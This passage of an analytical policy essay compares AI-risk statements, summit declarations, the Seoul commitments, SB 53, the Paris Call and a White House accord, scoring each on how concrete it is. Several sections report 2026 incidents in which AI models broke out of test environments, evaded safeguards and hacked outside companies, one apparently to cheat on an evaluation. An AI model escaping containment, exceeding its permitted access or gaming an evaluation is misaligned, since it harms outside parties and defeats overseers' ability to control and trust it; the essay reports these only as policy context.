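Some of these marks are debatable. The red lines call gets half a mark for its remedy because it specifies an international ban but not what the ban would cover. The superintelligence statement gets a mark for timing because its signatories wanted a ban straight away and gave conditions for ending it, though they didn't say who would impose the ban. The two fives are generous, since nobody has yet set the threshold for self-improvement and the body that would oversee containment doesn't exist.

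A statement's score doesn't predict how many signatories it gets. Four days after the self-improvement statement's release, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed it, while about 400 scientists signed the containment letter, which had the same score. The superintelligence statement got more than 50,000 signatures because any member of the public could sign it.

### Who signed once there was a remedy?

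Yoshua Bengio signed the pause letter, the extinction statement, the red lines call, the superintelligence statement and the containment letter. Geoffrey Hinton signed all but the pause letter, which appeared while he was still at Google. The 2023 extinction statement left out remedies that both men were ready to support then or soon afterwards.

The heads of the leading companies, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, signed the extinction statement but neither the pause letter nor the superintelligence statement, and they are not among the signatories featured by the red lines campaign. The campaign does list some of their senior colleagues: Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security; and Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company.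 These signatories were probably more willing to sign because they did not have to accept any particular red line.

A few company heads did sign a statement that called for specific action, the 2023 pause letter. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, signed both the letter and the extinction statement. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his AI company, xAI, a few months later. But the pause would have applied only to systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, so it would have held back OpenAI much more than Mostaque or Musk.

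People who thought the pause letter was too weak also signed the extinction statement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI would kill everyone, declined to sign the letter because it asked for too little. He did sign the one-sentence statement, as Scott Worley noted in a blog post praising its narrowness. The signatories therefore included both Yudkowsky, who wanted to shut down large training runs everywhere, indefinitely, and three men whose companies were conducting them.

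A California bill soon showed the limits of these signers' agreement. In 2024 the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and let the state sue them if they caused a catastrophe. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI and Google opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

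This resembles the case of the nine imaginary signers, who agreed on a danger but voted down each other's remedies. It doesn't quite prove that Altman would have refused every duty, since OpenAI said it wanted federal rules instead of state ones. But his support for federal rules also had limits. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate to introduce licensing, and two years later he told senators that a system of prior government approval would be "disastrous".

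By the autumn of 2026, the Center for AI Safety was collecting signatures for "a global slowdown through international agreements", with the help of YouTube creators who have more than 300 million subscribers between them. The campaign's website, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, calls on governments to track AI chips and create a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also reports that the heads of all four leading AI companies had publicly called for a slowdown, and that more than 1,300 of those companies' employees had asked the government to make one possible. Hendrycks had argued in 2023 that a menu of interventions would dilute the message, but his organisation seems to have decided since then that the message had got through.

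Company heads may find it easier to support a general slowdown than a duty on their own firm, because a slowdown would also hold back their rivals. But publicly calling for a slowdown doesn't bind anyone. In September 2026, the leading American developers signed a voluntary White House accord on safety that had no formal means of enforcement, according to Reuters.

### Did the 2023 statement change policy?

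In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers set the modest goal of bringing the risk "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming eccentric. They did well by that standard within a short time.

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Two weeks after its release, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told reporters that the world must take such warnings from scientists and developers seriously. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament and proposed an international scientific panel on AI. In October, Sunak quoted the statement in full in the speech that set out his plans for the first global AI safety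 summit, which was held at Bletchley Park.

These quotations are better evidence of influence than dates alone. The politicians seem to have cared more about the signatures than the argument. A prime minister who publicly worries about human extinction risks ridicule, but much less so if he is quoting hundreds of experts.

It is harder to show that the statement changed what any official did. Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei six days before it came out, and the British government had already announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the release, but his staff had surely been discussing it for longer. Bengio, Amodei and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had all signed, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July, but senators had already heard from Altman in May. When reporters asked the White House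 about the statement, the press secretary replied only that the country must first mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities.

The governments at Bletchley did not adopt the statement's wording either. They warned of "catastrophic" harm but did not mention extinction. No clause in their declaration can be traced to the statement, so any influence it had came from making the subject respectable.

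The 2023 statement probably changed what heads of government were willing to talk about, and it may have sped up the summit. There is little sign that it led to any enforceable duty. The European Union had already proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the one bill that the statement's organisers sponsored failed.

### The security incidents of 2026

In several cases in 2026, AI models broke out of poorly secured test environments and compromised outside systems. One creator on Team Human's website says he signed because of an incident that July in which, by his account, AI models hacked a real company to cheat on an evaluation.

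Much of the pressure for binding rules dates from the weeks after these incidents. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for red lines on 7 September. The company heads' calls for a slowdown, the self-improvement statement and the containment letter all came within about six weeks of his call. In the previous three years, the same company heads had signed a warning about extinction and kept training larger models.

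The content of the new demands also suggests that the incidents prompted the containment letter. The scientists who signed it asked developers to cut models off from outside networks and to report security failures, as one would expect after models had escaped through network connections. Nobody could have derived an incident registry from the sentence about extinction. Without the incidents, experts might well have published another letter in 2026, but it would probably have made different demands.

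The incidents were only one cause. Models were also becoming much more capable, which would have worried people even if every test environment had stayed secure. Public alarm over fallout had similarly helped campaigners against nuclear testing. The earlier AI statements had also left behind organisations and a list of people willing to sign. The organisers of the self-improvement statement cite the red lines call in their opening paragraph, and in *AI Safety Newsletter 65* the Center for AI Safety described the superintelligence statement as building on its own.

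Some experts and officials drew different lessons. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the containment letter. He has argued that the incidents mostly show engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act was already sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

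LeCun's view is a good reason to support containment standards, because standards can fix bad engineering. Someone who fears extinction and someone who thinks the fear is silly could both want models kept off the internet during dangerous tests. Sunstein would call that an incompletely theorized agreement. LeCun stayed away anyway, which suggests that the right kind of text is not enough, or perhaps that he disliked the people it would have associated him with.

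### Did the vagueness matter?

Critics of the 2023 statement objected more to its subject than to its lack of a remedy. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru complained that people who had invested billions of dollars in AI companies were now drawing attention to the danger of AI acting on its own. Others, including some at Human Rights Watch, wanted scientists to concentrate on known harms such as biased decisions and surveillance. Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once and need not choose between them.

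Hendrycks seems to have been right about public opinion. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. This doesn't settle how legislators divide their time, which is much more limited than people's capacity to worry.

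A second complaint was that the statement served the companies, either by advertising the power of their products or by helping them win rules that would shut out smaller rivals. OpenAI and Google's opposition to SB 1047 is some evidence against the claim about rules. The bill was aimed at the most expensive models, so it was a poor way to burden competitors, but one might still have expected companies that wanted such regulation not to oppose it. Their opposition fits better with the journalist David Meyer's suspicion that company heads liked the statement because it required nothing of them.

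The 2025 superintelligence statement provoked a more direct argument about vagueness. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thought people were signing something pleasant whose practical meaning they would hate. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball argued that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because a prohibition in one country would only leave superintelligence to others, and a global one would require an international organisation with enormous power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

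The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can usefully announce a shared value before they have a plan, because everyone then knows that others care, and more specific proposals can follow. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued that campaigners against child labour were right to demand a ban before anyone had settled the legal definition of "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate. That is true, but it is an objection to the policy and doesn't show that the campaigners should have waited.

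One exchange shows that people can badly misjudge which words will put others off. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had opposed ever building superintelligence. He objected to the condition that scientists must first agree it is safe, because he couldn't see how research towards that agreement would be allowed to proceed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised because he had taken that clause for a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have stayed silent, and he may be right, but organisers who add a clause to soften a statement should probably test it on an opponent first.

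Ball and Tegmark later debated in Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball's main point was that a ban would need a legal definition of what it forbids. A definition broad enough to catch dangerous systems would also catch useful ones, such as an AI that had largely solved mathematics and posed no threat. In practice, he feared, officials would forbid the model after next. But he argued that researchers can't tell whether such a model is safe without building at least large parts of it. The government would therefore have to license one group to build it, and that group would hold a dangerous monopoly.

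Tegmark answered that the law needn't mention superintelligence. Regulators could list the harms that society won't accept, and developers would have to persuade independent experts that the risk of each was low enough. He said nuclear regulators already work this way, because a company must calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years before it may build a reactor. He also cited thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed over 100,000 American babies, but there were around 10,000 victims worldwide. Very few were in the United States because the American drug regulator had refused to approve the drug, which supports his case better than his own account does.

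Ball noticed that Tegmark, who had been asked to defend a ban, was now defending a licensing system. Ball still disliked it, because established industries could use a general AI regulator to block any technology that threatened jobs. But he accepted that very large, unlikely disasters are a classic case where the ordinary threat of lawsuits is not enough, since no company could pay for the damage. Within twenty minutes the two men had moved from an abstract prohibition to what a regulator should require, and their disagreement had narrowed, as Sunstein would have predicted. The exchange also counts in Ball's favour, because a reader of the statement could not have known that one of its chief promoters would be satisfied with safety standards.

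The defenders' strongest point is that the signatures told people something new. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* records that the first signatories in October 2025 included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, as well as Hinton and Bengio, whose worries were already well known. A politician who had assumed that only one party cared about the issue learnt that the concern crossed party lines. The organisers arranged this with some care. A commenter on the forum post *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* recalled circulating the text in secret and thought that the organisers had secured some of the major names before it reached him.

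The wording was also minimal enough that people who would have written something else could sign it. Nate Soares, another researcher who warns of extinction, preferred a different text but signed to avoid "the narcissism of small differences". Researchers have since drafted an international agreement that would put the prohibition into effect, which is the order of events Alexander had described. It is unclear whether any government will take up the draft.

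There is some evidence that a statement that goes beyond minimal consensus can do lasting damage. Mowshowitz declined to sign the pause letter in 2023 but was glad at the time that it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad, because the letter weakened the better statement that followed and opponents used it for years to mock anyone worried about AI as someone who had wanted to halt everything in 2023. This is one observer's impression, and opponents looking for something to mock will usually find it. But the five-point score doesn't capture the risk that a specific demand will later become an embarrassment.

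### Where the red lines deadline stands

The red lines call asked for an international agreement to be operational and enforced by 31 December 2026. Less than four weeks before that deadline, governments had not agreed on a list of prohibitions or on who would enforce them.

The idea found support inside the UN. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that Türk, the UN rights chief, wanted the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to agree on common, independently verified limits. More than 27 heads of state and government called that month for AI to remain under human control. But the United States, where most leading developers are based, was hostile. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call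 for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). His deadline would fall almost eleven months after the campaign's. He suggested countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries still needed to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

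On their website, the campaign's organisers suggest two much easier steps for the end of 2026. Someone could initiate a General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing ministers could launch talks on a treaty. There was no sign of either by early December. In late September, the organisers were still using the self-improvement statement to ask governments to open negotiations.

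The call's organisers held six workshops in five countries, with participants from governments, companies and universities. They report that the same six dangers came up independently at each one: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. That is useful to know before a negotiation, but diplomats would still have to turn each topic into a rule specific enough that somebody could break it. A resolution initiated even on the last day of December would meet the goal on the call's website, but the 300 or so prominent people who signed the call had asked for a working agreement.

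## What has followed from governments' declarations on AI?

At an AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that the companies building them had a particular responsibility to test them. The declaration left each government free to choose its own policies.

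In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Mowshowitz calls the Bletchley Declaration the usual "diplomatic drek", but credits the summit with getting promises from the leading companies and laying the foundations for new institutions. The governments also backed a review of the scientific evidence, led by Yoshua Bengio, and planned further summits in South Korea and France. In Setear's terms, this was a vague first round with a second already scheduled.

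### Two deadlines for Paris

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the summit in France. In a safety framework, a developer explains which severe dangers it tests for, how much risk it will accept, and what it will do if a model exceeds that limit. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their limits. The group included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI (a Chinese company now called Z.ai). Four more companies joined later.

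Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union made a parallel promise to work on shared risk thresholds, which are levels of danger at which any developer would have to take precautions. They aimed to have proposals ready for the same summit. The United States signed this text, but China didn't.

By March 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had kept their promise to publish a framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had one before Seoul, so the promise can explain nine at most. It probably explains most of those, because Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 all published theirs, and xAI released a draft, in the first eleven days of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit. So many companies would be unlikely to publish so close together without the deadline.

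Governments had agreed to define the thresholds at the Paris summit, but they did not do so. TVC News wrote that Paris "went the other way". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a shift from safety to the adoption of AI, already visible in the summit's new name. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, participating organisations had to present their work on security threats in hotels around the city, and the discussion of Bengio's report took place in a back room.

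A company could write a framework alone, but a shared threshold required dozens of governments to agree. The AI summits also have no permanent secretariat, so each host can choose a different focus. By contrast, governments gave the unfinished work on CFCs to UNEP in 1985, and UNEP was still responsible for it two years later.

About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement of February 2025. According to an analysis on eTrade for all, a UN-backed site about digital trade, the signatories dealt with jobs, consumer protection and market concentration instead of long-term risks.

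The Paris summit's statement was very thin, yet both Britain and the United States refused to sign it. Britain wanted more in the text, while the United States was hostile to the whole effort. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, said the statement offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech against foreign rules that "tighten screws" on American technology companies, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit*.

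More than 80 countries sent delegations to the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States, Britain and China all signed its declaration, which had seven sections, called "chakras", on aims such as democratising access to AI resources. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) titled its paper on the declaration *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI").

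### Did the Seoul promise become law?

The companies' promise at Seoul is the best candidate for an AI declaration that later became binding. In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Two months earlier, the European Union published a code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI. Signatories that build the most powerful models write a similar document and send it to the regulator. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it explains are binding under the EU's AI Act, and a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.

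| | Seoul promise, 2024 | California's SB 53, 2025 | EU code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publication | Yes, except for sensitive details | Yes, with redactions | A summary, where needed to reduce risk |
| Who sets the risk limits | The company | The company | The company, subject to the regulator |
| Must it stop if risks exceed the limits? | Yes, in the extreme case | Not required | Yes |
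| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators wrote that major developers had already voluntarily adopted safety frameworks as an "industry best practice", but that not every developer reported enough to protect the public. The companies had promised to follow this practice at the Seoul summit, although the findings do not mention the summit.

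But the idea of compulsory frameworks predates the Seoul summit. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had introduced SB 1047 three months before Seoul. That bill, which was vetoed, also required safety plans. Anthropic had published its own framework in September 2023, even before the Bletchley summit.

The Seoul summit probably mattered because it led more companies to adopt safety frameworks. Legislators can call something best practice more convincingly when twelve companies do it than when three do. Companies that already had a framework also had less to change to comply with SB 53. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

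The European link is weaker. EU negotiators settled the AI Act's main duties in December 2023, and governments gave it their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. The Act already required makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so the summit could only have influenced the code of practice that spelled out these duties. The Act does not mention the summit, but its instruction to the code's drafters to take account of "international approaches" covers what was agreed in Seoul.

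METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written a template framework based mainly on the third draft of the EU code and partly on what companies' existing policies had in common. The code and the policies were evidently similar enough to combine, but this doesn't show which influenced the other. The code's drafters and the companies may both have borrowed from the frameworks that existed before Seoul.

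Both sets of rules meet the standard for a concrete agreement, because they name who must act and an official can punish a breach. But the Californian law has less depth than the Seoul promise. A company sets its own limits, and it may loosen them as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. California also left out the promise to withhold a model that exceeds the limits. The nuclear powers had likewise adopted only part of what Pauling's petition asked for.

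Even adopted laws can be delayed. In *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, the French group CeSIA complained that the EU was about to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by nearly two years, and that a law is no use if nobody enforces it. That delay concerns uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not the frontier models covered by the code.

### September 2026

At a G7 meeting in June 2026, President Emmanuel Macron urged the members to regulate advanced AI together. Sam Altman told them that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails and should not leave safety to technology companies. SecurityWeek reported that a dispute over access to AI models overshadowed the discussion, because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models a week earlier.

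The United Nations set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can make rules. The United States still voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, as did only one other country. When the Dialogue first met, in Geneva in July, 170 countries took part.

Two of the dialogue's co-leads, Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, later wrote in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) that the scientists and the diplomats were working on separate tracks with no structured way to talk to each other. They wanted the panel's evidence to reach the negotiators before the next meeting in May. They also proposed building a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the companies' Seoul commitments. Their proposal acknowledges Seoul more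 clearly than anything in SB 53 does, but the baseline would itself be voluntary.

Another problem is that frontier developers are basically concentrated in the United States and China, according to Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). The other 168 participants could agree on a great deal without changing what those companies do.

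On 21 September, after the summer's security incidents, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint call with colleagues from other countries. The copy on the Finnish president's website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not.

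The signatories mentioned AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards and broken into real systems. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models crossed certain capability thresholds.

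Two days later, Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue briefed the UN Security Council. Delangue runs Hugging Face, a company that OpenAI's AI agents had hacked that summer during a test. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, the three asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. The French report *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »* records that Amodei told the council badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. He had made roughly the same point in May 2023 by signing a one-sentence statement. The Security Council is the one UN body that can impose binding duties on every country, although the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

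Aguirre welcomed the week's speeches but said that countries should already be licensing AI developers, holding executives criminally liable for serious harm and barring from their markets any company that fails basic safety requirements. A single country could take any of these steps without waiting for a treaty.

On 29 September the leading American AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Donald Trump affirme que les leaders du secteur de l'IA ont signé* reports that Trump called it a "constitution" and "morally binding", while Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said it was voluntary. An accord that is only morally binding would not count as a concrete agreement.

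The accord later gained deadlines. In early December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. It will be easy to identify a company that has no auditor in January, whereas it was hard to identify a signatory that had failed to comply with the Bletchley Declaration. But the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and each company will presumably choose its own auditor.

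### What the Paris Call added and dropped

France had not signed the September call, but on 9 November Macron held his own meeting on AI safety. It produced the Paris Call, and this time companies signed alongside governments. The Paris Call cites the September text and covers much of the same ground, so the two are easy to compare.

| Subject | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
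|---|---|---|
| Testing | "Mandatory" before release | Compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Outside evaluators | Must have "sufficient access" | Developers support their work "as appropriate" |
| Test results | Nothing specific | Signatories agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format |
| Serious incidents | Governments should share reports | Signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting |
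| Shutting models down | Nothing | Developers commit to mechanisms for this, including during training |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing | Governments commit to confidential channels |
| International body | UN members "explore creating" one | None, though signatories may explore a mechanism for incidents |
| Shared risk limits | Thresholds that would bring states together | None |
| Deadline | None | None |

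The most important change is that in Paris the developers made promises themselves, using the word "commit". The governments that signed in September were largely telling other people what to do, and no company had accepted the mandatory tests. But the developers qualified several of their commitments. They promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep that promise without changing what it does.

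The shutdown commitment has no such escape clause. It is also easy to meet, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can normally switch it off already. The signatories limited the duty to operations "within their control", which leaves out copies that other people have downloaded, and they did not say when a developer would have to shut a model down. If Linos and Pegram's findings on human rights institutions also apply to AI companies, the companies will install the shutdown mechanisms and do less about outside evaluation, where the wording is flexible.

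The promise to comply with national safety standards is also firmly worded, but what it requires depends on the country. It adds little for developers in countries without such standards, or for developers in Europe, who already have to obey the AI Act.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA said the Paris Call lacks teeth. She also noted that it sets no shared risk limits. Suppose two developers test whether their models help amateurs make a dangerous virus, and both find that the models triple an amateur's chance of success. One had set its limit at a doubling, so it withholds its model, while the other had set its limit at five times, so it releases its model. Both can publish their results in the agreed format, and neither has broken a promise in the Paris Call.

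CeSIA helps run the campaign for red lines, so it was likely to judge the text by whether it contained any. Some signatories might also have refused to sign a text with shared limits. Comparable test results could make limits easier to negotiate later, much as shared monitoring helped governments set limits on acid rain. But someone would still have to start that negotiation, and the signatories set no date for it.

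Official lists of the signatories differ. The list published on 9 November in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has six governments and ten companies. The latest list, from 10 November, is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, making nine governments, and has nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Japanese company Sakana AI appears only on the Canadian list. The Dutch copy also includes "verification" among the urgent priorities, a word missing from the Canadian one.

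Only five governments signed both the September call and the Paris Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The United States and China signed neither, although Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, attended the Paris meeting. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, but both companies have agreed to the White House timetable.

Britain has said it will take international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The group, which usually works by consensus, includes both the United States and China, so it could bring in the countries whose signatures matter most.

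Participants in the last summit of the autumn, held in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, issued a Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. But as Xinhua describes it, the main request was for governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants suggested shared regional pools of the chips that run AI models. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said they had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The two aims are related because poorer countries can't evaluate models without computers and trained staff. The ozone negotiators won over India and China with a fund, and an AI treaty with wide membership may need something similar.

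### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments began discussing weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision long before they discussed frontier AI. In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, decided to take up the subject. They make decisions by consensus.

In 2019 governments endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, which state that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are a fairly clear example of an incompletely specified agreement. Governments can accept them whether they want a person to approve every strike or think a commander takes enough responsibility by switching the weapon on.

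Many governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty at the convention's review conference in 2021. Russia, India and the United States were among those opposed, so under the consensus rule the conference couldn't agree to it. Support was much wider outside that forum. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for a resolution to continue work on the subject, and only three voted against. (Supporting further talks is much easier than accepting a ban, so this overstates support for a treaty.)

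On 21 November 2026 the parties finally agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draw up a text. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. According to Aguirre's institute, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York in late September had asked for negotiations on a binding treaty to begin at this conference.

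The governments had already left the question of legal force open in 2023, when they told their experts to work out elements of an "instrument" without deciding in advance what kind it would be. This kept the opponents in the talks, and three years later it was still the easiest wording to agree on.

Russia and the United States had strong military reasons to resist a treaty, and had been resisting since before 2019. The consensus rule let them block one whatever the 2019 principles contained. The principles therefore do not seem to explain the delay, although a government that opposes new law can cite the principle that existing law already applies.

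In 1996 parties to the same convention agreed by consensus on weak limits on landmines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, without the consensus rule, and 122 of them signed a complete ban in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the same route, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay outside it.

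### Are the texts becoming thicker?

The marks below use the same five points as before. The White House accord's marks include the dates that companies accepted in December.

| Text | Danger | Remedy | Who must act | By when | Who checks | Total | Signed or agreed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons principles, 2019 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2½ | All parties, including the US and China |
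| Bletchley, November 2023 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2½ | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3½ | 27 countries and the EU, including the US |
| Seoul companies, May 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 16 companies, later 20 |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | About 60 countries, including China |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | More than 80 countries, including the US and China |
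| Call for Control, September 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 3½ | 21 countries and the European Commission (22 September) |
| White House accord, September 2026 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 4 | Six companies, with the US president |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 3½ | 9 governments and 9 companies (10 November) |
| Autonomous weapons decision, November 2026 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | All parties, including the US and China |
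| Bridgetown, November 2026 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Issued by the summit |

The summit texts became more substantial from Bletchley to Seoul, were almost empty in Paris and New Delhi, and became more substantial again in the autumn of 2026. This recovery, like that of the experts' statements, came after the security incidents. No text scores more than half a mark on who checks, and the texts that earn it rely on auditors, evaluators or institutions that governments or companies have yet to appoint or create.

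Thicker texts have attracted fewer countries, but the totals depend largely on whom the host invited. The two texts that score ½ attracted about 60 and more than 80 countries, while none of the summit texts or joint calls that score 3½ attracted more than 27. Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists the leaders of eight foreign countries at Macron's November meeting, and all eight countries are on the Dutch list of signatories. Counting France and the United States, nine of the ten governments present signed.

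A separate series of summits on military AI allows a better comparison, because the hosts invited a similar range of governments each time. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, and the United States and China were not among them. Yasmin Afina, of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones.

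Relations between the United States and its allies had also worsened by then, so the wording was not solely to blame. Dislike of detail doesn't explain the US government's record either. It rejected the nearly empty Paris statement of 2025 and a UN panel that can only write reports, yet it got six companies to accept safety teams, auditors and a timetable. Removing clauses from an international text would do little to gain Trump's support, because he objects to other countries having any say over American AI.

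## Would a framework convention on AI work?

Hosts of AI summits have been free to drop questions that earlier summits left open. A framework convention would make that harder, because its members would have a permanent conference. Governments have already written a framework convention on AI, but it deals with human rights and barely touches on catastrophic risks. Researchers have proposed others that would go much further.

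### What the proposals contain

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), Villalobos and Maas compare a framework convention on AI with separate treaties on individual problems. They think a framework convention is better when governments disagree about details or when nobody yet knows which rules would work. Maas had earlier co-written the proposal to apply Sunstein's idea to AI policy.

Villalobos and Maas mainly fear that rival groups of countries will write competing treaties. The United States and its allies might agree on light safety rules for AI models, while China and many poorer countries agreed on sharing the benefits of AI. A single convention with a vague duty on each subject could keep both groups in the same talks until they were ready to write protocols. Villalobos and Maas also worry that a detailed treaty written hastily would lock in bad rules, because governments rarely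 manage to amend treaties. This worry is less convincing, since negotiators can make even a detailed treaty easy to update, as they did with the Montreal Protocol.

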